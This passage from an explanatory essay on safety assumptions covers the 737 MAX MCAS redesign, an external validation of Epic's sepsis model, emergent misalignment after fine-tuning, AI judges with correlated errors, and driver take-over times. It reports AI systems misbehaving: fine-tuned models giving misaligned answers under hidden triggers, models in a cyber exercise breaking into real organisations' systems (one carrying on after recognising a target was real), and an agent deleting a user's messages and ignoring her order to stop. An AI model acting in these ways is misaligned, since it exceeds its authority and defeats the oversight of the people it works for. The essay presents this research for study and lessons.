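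The board also recommended that engineers consider software errors when deciding which components are critical, and that the rocket send more data to the ground when a component fails. On Flight 501, only the first SRI to stop could transmit certain details, so investigators had to get the rest from the wreckage.

The European Space Agency's notice of planned repairs is good evidence of what the agency intended, but it does not show which recommendations engineers had carried out before Flight 502, the next launch.

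### The MCAS redesign

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. Boeing kept MCAS, which the MAX still needs to meet the rules on how the control column feels, but changed when it can act and how far it can move the stabilizer.

The flight control computers now compare the readings from the two AOA vanes. According to the FAA, if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers switch off the Speed Trim System, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The false readings on all three flights would have far exceeded the threshold. FAA flight tests confirmed that the aircraft can fly and land safely with the system off.

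When the vanes agree to within 5.5 degrees, the computers use the median of the left reading, the right reading and the previous result. The result can rise only if both vanes read above it, and fall only if both read below it, so a single vane that swings back and forth cannot make the result swing with it.

A vane that reads 5 degrees too high would still pass the comparison, so Boeing also limited what a false activation can do. MCAS now starts only when the AOA rises past its threshold while the flaps are up and the pilots are flying manually. It can then move the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees in total until the AOA falls again. Pilots can still interrupt it, but releasing the trim switches no longer starts a new command.

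In the earlier example, a pilot who trimmed for eight seconds after each MCAS command was 6.1 degrees out of trim by the end of the fifth command. With the new software, the first command still moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilot still recovers 1.6, but no second command follows, so the error stays at 0.9 degrees.

MCAS could still activate several times if the AOA signal rose and fell repeatedly, so the computers also compare the stabilizer's position with where it was when MCAS first activated. They switch MCAS off if the difference reaches a limit. Boeing set the limit so that pilots can always keep the aircraft level with the column alone, without using the trim or cutout switches. Given the other changes, the FAA does not expect the limit to be reached.

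After the redesign, the guarantee in the MCAS contract no longer depends on *τ*, the pilot's response time. It depends mainly on the two vanes not giving similar false readings at the same time. This is a much safer assumption because bird strikes and faulty repairs usually affect only one vane.

If the aircraft's electronics detect an electrical fault in one vane's circuit, the computers ignore that vane instead of comparing the two, and MCAS continues to work from the other. Boeing's short public summary, *What does MCAS do?*, leaves out this exception and states that MCAS activates only if both sensors agree. The exception seems reasonable. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and such a failure could cause only one command of up to 2.5 degrees.

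### What still depends on pilots

The FAA set a broader requirement for the redesign: after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safety must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. This requirement led Boeing and the FAA to find a danger unrelated to the vanes. A fault in a flight control computer's processor or memory could push the nose down, and the crew would again have to respond in time. The failure was very unlikely, but Boeing reclassified it as catastrophic, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). The board's members, who included experts from NASA and the US Air Force, had not worked on the original certification.

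Each flight control computer now compares the other's trim commands with its own calculation. If they differ for a total of one second, the checking computer blocks the other's commands. At MCAS's speed, the stabilizer moves a quarter as far in that second as it would in the time Boeing had allowed for a pilot to respond. The check guards against a broken chip, but not against a design error in the software, because both computers would share it. It also requires both computers to be working, so airlines can no longer carry passengers with one out of service.

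| Failure | Original MAX | Redesigned MAX |
|---|---|---|
| A false AOA reading activates MCAS | Pilots had to stop and reverse each movement | The computers switch MCAS off or limit its movement |
| A computer fault moves the stabilizer | Pilots had to respond in time | The other computer blocks the command |
| A false AOA reading causes a false stall warning and unreliable airspeed | Pilots had to recognise the problem and carry out steps from memory | Pilots still have to do this |

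The last row describes the main remaining situation in which crews need to respond promptly. The FAA's advisory board wrote that crews should carry out the memory steps for unreliable airspeed immediately. Yet the alert for disagreeing airspeeds is amber, the colour of a caution, and its checklist only sends pilots to another checklist that contains the steps. The board wanted Boeing to give the airspeed and angle-of-attack alerts a more suitable priority. This issue was still unresolved when the MAX returned to service.

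Pilots may still have to trim by hand after using the cutout switches. Boeing's data showed that turning the trim wheel could take more than 50 pounds of force within the aircraft's normal and operational envelopes. FAA rules set no maximum force for this wheel, only a general requirement that flying the aircraft should not take exceptional strength. The advisory board accepted a later Boeing report that the forces met this requirement.

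### New procedures and training

Boeing revised the runaway-stabilizer checklist in two ways that reflect what happened on the accident flights. The checklist now applies to any stabilizer movement that doesn't suit the flight conditions, as well as to continuous movement, so pilots would no longer have reason to rule it out because MCAS paused between commands. It also includes steps for reducing the force on the column with electric trim and controlling speed with the thrust levers, with a note that slowing down makes the manual trim wheel easier to turn.

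Before flying the MAX again, US airline pilots had to complete ground and simulator training. In the simulator they practised handling an MCAS activation near a stall, a runaway stabilizer that required manual trim, and a falsely high angle-of-attack reading on take-off.

Boeing and the FAA also used airline crews to test the assumptions about pilots. Four crews, one from outside the United States, each flew at least four of seven realistic scenarios in an engineering simulator, without being told to take particular actions. The scenarios included an AOA vane that read 40 degrees wrong and one that broke off during take-off.

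This was a much better test than moving the stabilizer in an otherwise normal cockpit, but it included only four crews. Even if all four handled the same failure correctly, we could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 53% of crews would mishandle it. A test this small can't show that a mistake is rare, though it can reveal a common one. The redesign makes this limitation less serious because far less now depends on the crew.

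### Objections to the repairs

Boeing did not bring back the previous 737's cutout switches, which let pilots disable the automatic trim and keep their own electric trim. With them, the Ethiopian crew could have stopped MCAS without losing the easiest way to re-trim. The FAA's advisory board recommended no change. It argued that the new MCAS and the existing procedures were sufficient, that no current checklist used separate switches, and that pilots who improvised could make matters worse. The argument about checklists is weak, since Boeing could have rewritten them, but the new limits on MCAS remove most of the need for separate switches.

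Foreign regulators raised a different objection, that a false AOA reading could still make the control column shake for the rest of the flight. They suggested letting pilots stop the shaking by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA tried this in 42 simulator tests. The pilots could not reach the breaker with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. Pulling the wrong breaker could also create new hazards. Because the FAA ranked the false warning as only "major", it concluded that the proposal would do more harm than good.

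Boeing once gave a false MCAS activation the same ranking. This time the FAA had better evidence, including the tests with airline crews and the service record of similar failures on the previous 737. The tests show that the circuit breaker was a poor solution, but not that a continuous false warning is harmless. A switch within easy reach would have avoided the main objection.

The advisory board's findings on trim support the simulator training, even though the redesigned MCAS is less demanding for pilots. The board found that the preliminary accident reports suggested weaknesses in how both crews understood and used trim, and it recommended extra trim training for pilots of every 737 model. It wrote that Boeing's estimate of how often crews would mismanage the trim might have seemed reasonable before the crashes but looked "optimistic" afterwards. The board did agree with the FAA's training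 specialists that computer-based instruction was enough for the redesigned MCAS, and the FAA notes that Boeing proposed the simulator session partly because the aircraft had been out of service for over a year.

### Changes to certification

Unlike with the original MCAS, the FAA kept all the approvals for the redesign to itself. Its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. Boeing wrote one integrated safety analysis of the Speed Trim System, covering the parts that feed information to MCAS and those that MCAS affects, so FAA engineers could trace a vane fault through to the stabilizer in a single document. The FAA also required the software update to meet the objectives of ARP4754A, an industry guideline that Boeing had applied only in part to the original aircraft.

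These steps applied to one project, but in December 2020 Congress made broader changes in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It also generally prevents the FAA from delegating approval of a critical design feature until the agency has reviewed and validated its assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA had delegated approval of the original MCAS without such a review.

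The FAA issued two sets of rules in 2024. *Safety Management Systems* (2024) required more aviation companies, including manufacturers, to have a formal system for finding and managing risks. *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for assessing the safety of an airliner's systems, including its flight controls. Aviation Daily's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* links the assessment rule to four recommendations from three accident investigations. It describes these concerns as long-standing, which suggests that the rule was not only a response to the MAX accidents.

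The FAA issued new guidance with the assessment rule. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, describes acceptable ways to show that systems are safe, but manufacturers can propose others. The FAA presents it as a supplement to engineering and operational judgement, so the quality of an assessment still depends on the people who make it. The companion guidance on flight controls, the FAA's *AC 25.671-1* (2024), covers pilots' awareness of how much control they have left. Repeated MCAS commands had reduced the control available to the 737 MAX pilots.

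### The NTSB's seven recommendations

The NTSB had asked for more specific changes to how manufacturers treat pilots' responses. In a letter to the head of the FAA, the NTSB (2019) made seven recommendations, numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16. The FAA commented on each in November 2020.

| Recommendation | What the NTSB wanted | FAA's position in November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Boeing should reconsider MAX failures for which it assumed an immediate response, taking all the alerts into account, and improve the design or training where needed | It had reviewed the new safety analysis, procedures and training |
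| A-19-11 | Other airliner manufacturers should do the same | It was developing a plan |
| A-19-12 | The FAA should tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 and encourage them to consider it | It gave the same answer as for A-19-11 |
| A-19-13 and A-19-14 | The FAA should develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, then put them into its rules and guidance | It would consider them in a wider research plan |
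| A-19-15 and A-19-16 | The FAA should develop standards for systems that help pilots identify the most important failure, then require such systems | It would consider them in the same plan |

The FAA had therefore acted on the MAX recommendation but described only plans for the others. Its comments also do not mean the NTSB had accepted its response, since the FAA said it would send its formal responses separately.

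The NTSB's strongest objection was that repairing MCAS would leave in place the process the FAA had used to approve it and was still using to certify other aircraft. The 2020 law addresses part of this problem by requiring the FAA to validate assumptions about people, but manufacturers still need a good method for testing those assumptions.

Manufacturers have begun to develop such methods. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed the recommendations made after the MAX crashes. Its review covered assumptions about crews, response times and the choice of representative pilots (GAMA, 2023). GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a method for predicting crew errors, in which engineers write down their assumptions, analyse each task and then look for mistakes the crew could make. In December 2025, GAMA published *Role & Selection of Pilots for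 Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), a guide to choosing pilots for tests.

Together, these publications address much of what went wrong in Boeing's assessment, but they are industry guidance, and publishing them does not oblige manufacturers to follow them.

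## What does a reused AI model assume about its use?

Ariane 5's inertial reference system (SRI) worked only while one variable, the horizontal bias (BH), stayed below a fixed limit. A trained AI model also works only under certain conditions, but its developers can rarely state them as a limit on one variable. They adjust the model's internal values, sometimes billions of them, until it gives good answers on a large set of examples, then test it on others. Their evidence that the model works comes from these examples, so anyone who reuses it assumes that the new cases are similar enough.

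### Why a range check is not enough

Suppose the owner of an office lift installs a camera and a model that estimates the load from the picture. The developer trained the model on pictures of office workers, and its estimates are usually within 50 kg of the true load. A hospital buys the same system for a lift that carries beds and oxygen cylinders. The camera still supplies brightness values between 0 and 255, so a range check like the one BH lacked would accept every picture. The model still produces an estimate each time without raising an exception. Someone has to weigh the load to discover that the estimates are wrong.

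Checking each input separately also misses unusual combinations. If a medical model uses 20 measurements and we note only whether each is high or low, they can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. Records of 405,000 patients could include at most 39% of these combinations. The model doesn't need an example of every one, because training is meant to find patterns that carry over to new cases. But an installer can't tell from a list of permitted ranges which new cases the model will handle well.

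Engineers can add a detector that warns when an input looks unlike the training data. They then have to decide how different an input must be to trigger a warning, and the detector can miss a change in what an input means. For example, if a hospital starts giving antibiotics as a precaution, an antibiotic order looks the same in the record as before, but it is weaker evidence of infection.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

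Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic medical records to many American hospitals, released a model that regularly recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

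Researchers often judge such models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on patients at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalisations. The model caught 843 of these cases (33%) and missed 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. The same number of alerts given out at random would have caught about 463 cases, so the model was of some use, but much less than Epic's figures suggested.

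In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh attributes the gap in accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic calculated its figures correctly, but they measured how well the model picked out patients whose sepsis clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Hospitals wanted to find patients before clinicians recognised the sepsis.

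The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study of 77,000 adults at the same centre that measured how much this mattered. The AUROC was 0.87, better than Epic had claimed, when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the model's input data reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. The model seems to have depended on clinicians having already begun the care it was supposed to prompt.

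| Version and test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's own figures | 0.76–0.83 |
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–2019 (Wong and colleagues) | 0.63 |
| Version 1, Michigan, whole stay (University of Michigan) | 0.87 |
| Version 1, Michigan, before a blood culture order (University of Michigan) | 0.53 |
| Version 1, nine hospitals in one network | 0.54–0.72 |
| Version 2, four health systems, each with local tuning | 0.82–0.92 |

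Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report the nine-hospital figures in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. They combined all the published external tests they could find and calculated an average of 0.65 for version 1. The model's results varied widely within one network. It did worst, at 0.54 and 0.56, in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and best in two where fewer than 5% did. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that the model performed worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

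Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and let each hospital tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It did better than version 1 at every site, and its results were broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. When hospitals set it to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of its alerts were still false. As of August 2025, 95 organisations used version 2, while more than 100 still used the original.

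A hospital that tunes the model locally no longer has to assume that it resembles Epic's development sites. It makes the easier assumption that it resembles its own recent past. Local tuning also makes settings harder to share between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

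A model in use can also change the environment researchers test it in. Wong, Currey and colleagues identified sepsis partly by whether clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert might prompt them to do. The model would then look more accurate because people had acted on its alerts. Sepsis rates at the four sites did not change after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably not large.

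The result depends on how sepsis is defined, even for the same model and patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one locally trained copy of version 2 against three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 under a definition meant for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.94 under one based on hospital quality reporting. A claim such as "AUROC 0.89" is therefore incomplete unless it states the definition of sepsis, the hospital, and which predictions the researchers counted.

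### When fine-tuning makes an old safety test out of date

The sepsis model's first version moved between hospitals unchanged, like the SRI, but customers of large language models often change the model. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job. If they then rely on safety tests of the original model, they assume that the extra training changed only what they intended.

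Betley and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that this assumption can be badly wrong. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code that users hadn't asked for, and didn't warn them. When they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. A matching model trained on secure code did not behave this way.

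Another language model graded the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). The best-known result, that 20% of answers were misaligned, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better estimate of how often the behaviour occurs.

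Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models, giving them 240 unfinished sentences to complete. They counted a model as affected only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little. GPT-4o was affected. Only two of the open models were affected in both training runs, and three more were affected in one. The two affected in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four model families it tested, which fits this pattern because the two open models among them were also very large.

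However, the effect also depends on the training data, so size is not a reliable safeguard. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which a model with 32 billion parameters showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on medical data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 34.5% on risky financial advice and 27.3% on extreme sports.

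Fine-tuning on harmless data may also cause misalignment. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, describes fine-tuning models on unusual tastes, including a set of aesthetic preferences. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of the coherent answers counted as misaligned, roughly the rate other researchers found after training on insecure code. The critique concludes that emergent misalignment can occur without any malicious examples. However, rates this low are hard to interpret without a comparison like Schreiber and Goldstein's.

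The most important follow-up study for reuse, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), examined three ways of preventing misalignment caused by bad training data, such as mixing the bad examples with good ones. All three worked on the usual test questions, but the misaligned answers came back when the researchers changed the questions to resemble that data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

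The gap was wider with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. The misalignment rate on the usual questions never exceeded 0.4%, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. When they asked the model to format its answers as a Python string, which made the questions look a little like programming tasks, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code. Further training on 10,000 good examples did not reliably remove the effect.

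As with service records, even thousands of good answers to ordinary questions are little evidence of how a model will answer questions with a trigger in them. With the fish recipes, the researchers knew the trigger because they had planted it. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records may not know that the records contain bad examples, let alone what those examples have in common.

Schreiber and Goldstein are more hopeful and argue that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, they could have stopped early, kept at least 90% of the new skill and seen no significant misalignment. With one large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, stopping at step 8 of 40 was early enough in both runs. Early stopping takes little effort and seems worth doing, but it may not remove all the misalignment. On adversarial prompts, the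 early-stopped DeepSeek model did about as well as its secure-code counterpart, but an early-stopped Qwen model did as badly as the fully trained one. Anyone who fine-tunes a model should therefore test it again, including with questions that resemble the new training data.

### New tools and a false statement about the test

A model's environment can also change while the model stays the same. In a chat, a wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. If a developer gives the same model a tool that runs commands, a wrong answer can take effect without a person acting on it, much as a false reading from the 737's angle-of-attack vane could move the tail once Boeing added MCAS.

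The chance of an error also grows with the length of the task. Suppose that in testing, a model proposes a harmful command once in 1,000 answers. If it then works alone on tasks that take 50 commands each, and the errors are independent, about 4.9% of tasks will include at least one harmful command. The test result is still correct, but an error rate that was acceptable for single answers in a chat may be far too high for an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps.

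Safety tests of agents also rely on assumptions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the company's Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems. The prompt stated that the exercise was a simulation and that there was no internet access. However, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left the machines connected to the internet without either company knowing. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later reviewed, a model gained access to real organisations' systems, in most cases treating them as part of the exercise.

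Unlike the limit on BH, this assumption was stated explicitly in Anthropic's prompt, but nobody had checked it against the machines. It was the reason for telling the models that nothing they could reach was real, and it made running them without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products seem safe. Both protections failed when the assumption proved false. The false statement doesn't fully explain the incidents, since one model carried on after recognising that a target was real. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet before testing among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

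### Using several models to check one another

Both of Ariane 5's SRIs stopped within a tenth of a second of each other because they ran the same software. A company that uses AI might try to avoid this kind of shared failure by having one developer's model check the work of another's. The more often the two models make the same mistakes, the less this helps.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.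 Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong options are more tempting than others, which would lead people to make matching mistakes too. Whatever the cause, a second model used as a check misses the errors it shares with the first.

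Suppose two models each get 10% of such four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, both are wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.33%. If instead the second model is wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong, and their answers match in 60% of those cases, they give the same wrong answer on 3% of questions, nine times as many. (The 60% is from Kim and colleagues, and the other assumed figures are invented.) The second model still gives a different answer for 70% of the first one's errors, so it is much more useful than a second identical SRI. But two models that make the same mistake appear to confirm each other, whereas the two SRIs stopped supplying navigation data when they failed.

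The same problem affects AI models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The misalignment experiments also rely on such judges. Schreiber and Goldstein had two models from different companies score the same 100 completions and found moderate agreement. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but less so than the same level of agreement between two people who had judged independently.

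### Ways of writing the assumptions down

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, bases its machine learning guidance on the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. For a camera system that recognises runways, these might include height, distance, light, weather and type of runway. The developer has to show that the training and test data cover that domain. This replaces a vague requirement of similarity with a list that people can check, although the list includes only the conditions that somebody thought of.

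Version 2 of the sepsis model has a clear condition of this kind. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if complete blood count results aren't yet available. A hospital can check this automatically and work out what share of its sepsis cases the model would miss as a result. Wong, Currey and colleagues had to leave out patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The AUROC of 0.82 for Michigan therefore doesn't apply to those patients. A hospital with a slow laboratory would lose more of the model's benefit than one with a fast laboratory.

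Developers of large language models usually release each major model with a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what they found. The card describes the model as released, so it can't cover a version that a customer has fine-tuned or connected to new tools.

The EU's AI Act makes some of this documentation mandatory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy it reached in testing, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also specify what input data the system needs. This requirement is close to what the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted for equipment that contains software, and it too covers only the limits a provider knows about or can foresee.

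Article 25 deals with reuse more directly. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the legal duties of a provider. A firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would take on these duties, and could not simply rely on the chatbot developer's tests. The original developer generally has to cooperate and share information, unless it has clearly ruled out such uses. The article also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, with an exception for some free and open-source tools. That agreement could also include a contract in the engineering sense, which states what a component assumes about its use and what it guarantees in return.

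These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

### Proofs that depend on a model of the world

Some researchers want developers to prove that an AI system is safe, as engineers can prove that a conversion will not overflow. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical systems. Above some level of risk or capability, the developer would have to demonstrate this. The proposal has three parts:

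- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model.

The guarantee therefore depends on the world model, which serves as the assumption in an assume-guarantee contract. A proof about a sepsis alarm would need a world model that included how clinicians order tests, since the first version of Epic's model depended on that. The proof would also need a specification that defined sepsis, and which patients count as having it depends on which of the three standard definitions is used.

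Critics object that nobody can write an accurate enough model of hospitals, markets or human behaviour, and that a proof based on a wrong model would create false confidence. Supporters reply that an inexact world model can still be useful, because it can allow for a range of behaviour wide enough to include what really happens, and a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup if events fall outside that range.

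The reply is convincing for systems with a narrow job and well-understood physics, such as power plant control, but weaker for a general assistant. The more possibilities a world model allows, the less anyone can prove, just as an analyser can't show that the conversion is safe without a limit on BH's growth. A failed attempt at a proof can still be informative, because the developer has to write down what the system depends on and then finds out which of those conditions nobody can support.

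### Where the comparison with Ariane fails

BH had a sharp limit, so the Ariane 5 team needed only to know whether the value would exceed it. A model's performance usually declines gradually, as the sepsis model's did from one hospital to the next, and the model can still be useful on cases its developers never considered. Whoever installs it therefore has to decide how much decline is acceptable.

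The Ariane 5 team could also have calculated from the planned trajectory whether the reused software would work. Nobody can calculate how accurate a sepsis model will be at a hospital from a description of that hospital. Someone has to run the model on the hospital's patients and wait to see who develops sepsis.

Unlike a rocket project, a hospital can try a model in its real environment without relying on it. At Mass General Brigham, the Massachusetts health system that Dutta and colleagues studied, version 2 scored every adult patient every 15 minutes for more than five months, while the scores stayed hidden from clinicians. The researchers could measure its accuracy on 198,494 encounters before the hospitals decided whether to use it. A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond once the alerts appear, and most of those alerts will be false.

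## When does an AI system's safety depend on a person reacting in time?

A system's safety depends on a person's reaction whenever its developer tolerates a fault, expecting somebody to notice and correct it. Boeing tolerated false MCAS activations because it expected pilots to correct them. Carmakers make the same kind of assumption when they let an automated car hand control back to its driver, and so do software companies when they let an AI agent delete files once a user clicks "approve".

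### What such a claim has to state

"A person will catch it" is too vague to test. A developer who makes this claim needs to specify five things.

| What the claim must state | MCAS | A coding agent that asks permission |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | A turning trim wheel and a heavier column | The text of a command, but often not its effect |
| How long they have | A few seconds | As long as they like before approving, perhaps no time afterwards |
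| What else is happening | A shaking column and conflicting airspeeds | Other work, and dozens of harmless requests |
| What they can still reverse | The stabilizer's movement, most easily while the trim motor is on | A deleted file if there is a backup, but not a leaked password |
| How often they succeed | Nearly always, by assumption | Unknown until someone plants a fault and counts |

The lower the success rate, the rarer the fault has to be. If an agent proposes a destructive command once in 10,000 actions and its user stops half of them, one action in 20,000 does damage. The other four items help show what success rate is realistic.

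Users often can't tell from an agent's permission request what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 reports, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script could contain anything. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, usually to avoid hundreds of such requests.

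An attempt to stop the agent can also come too late or fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents involving agents, includes cases where an agent finished a harmful action before anyone could reasonably have reacted. In 25 of the 42 failed interventions with less autonomous agents, the agent carried on or did something worse after the user objected. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

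### How quickly drivers take over

Drivers using partial automation have to keep watching the road, while those using conditional automation may do something else until the car signals them to take over. Researchers have been studying for two decades how long drivers need to respond to that signal.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the car's request, or from the event that called for a response, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 mean times reported in the studies averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The studies date from 2000 to 2018 and nearly all used simulators, so they are better evidence about what slows drivers down than about how today's drivers perform on real roads.

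Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to take-over time on average. Drivers were a full second faster the second time they had to take over. They were 1.35 seconds slower when they had more time available, which suggests that people use some of the time they are given. A developer therefore can't apply a take-over time measured in one situation to another without checking that it still holds.

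Average reaction time is the wrong figure for a safety claim. Suppose a car crashes unless its driver takes over within 10 seconds. In one group of 100 drivers, everyone takes 4 seconds. In another, 99 drivers take 2 seconds and one takes 60, so the average is 2.58 seconds. The second group is faster on average, but its slowest driver crashes, while nobody in the first group does.

Real response times have a long tail of slow responses too. As an illustration, suppose drivers' times average 2.72 seconds, with an invented standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal curve, which has such a tail. Then suppose a handheld device adds 1.33 seconds to the average and increases the spread in proportion. (Zhang and colleagues found that the spread generally rises with the average.)

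| | Average | Slower than 4 s | Slower than 7 s | Slower than 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | 2.72 s | 16% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Holding a device | 4.05 s | 41% | 9.4% | 2.2% |

The device raises the average response time by about half, but it makes a response slower than 10 seconds about eight times as likely. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some drivers could take much longer than the averages they collected, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They add that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. It would count a two-second response as fast even if the driver then swerved into another car.

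### What the car does if nobody responds

UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, accounts for drivers who react slowly or not at all. The car keeps driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts bringing itself to a stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, though it may start at once if there is a severe failure. According to the summary of the regulation reproduced by MarkLines, the car must also suspend whatever the driver was doing on its built-in displays as soon as it makes the request. This removes one distraction, but the driver could still be using a handheld phone.

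On the invented figures above, about 2% of drivers holding a device would fail to respond within 10 seconds. They might crash in a car with no fallback. Under Regulation 157, the car should stop, which can be dangerous on a motorway but is usually much safer than continuing with nobody in control.

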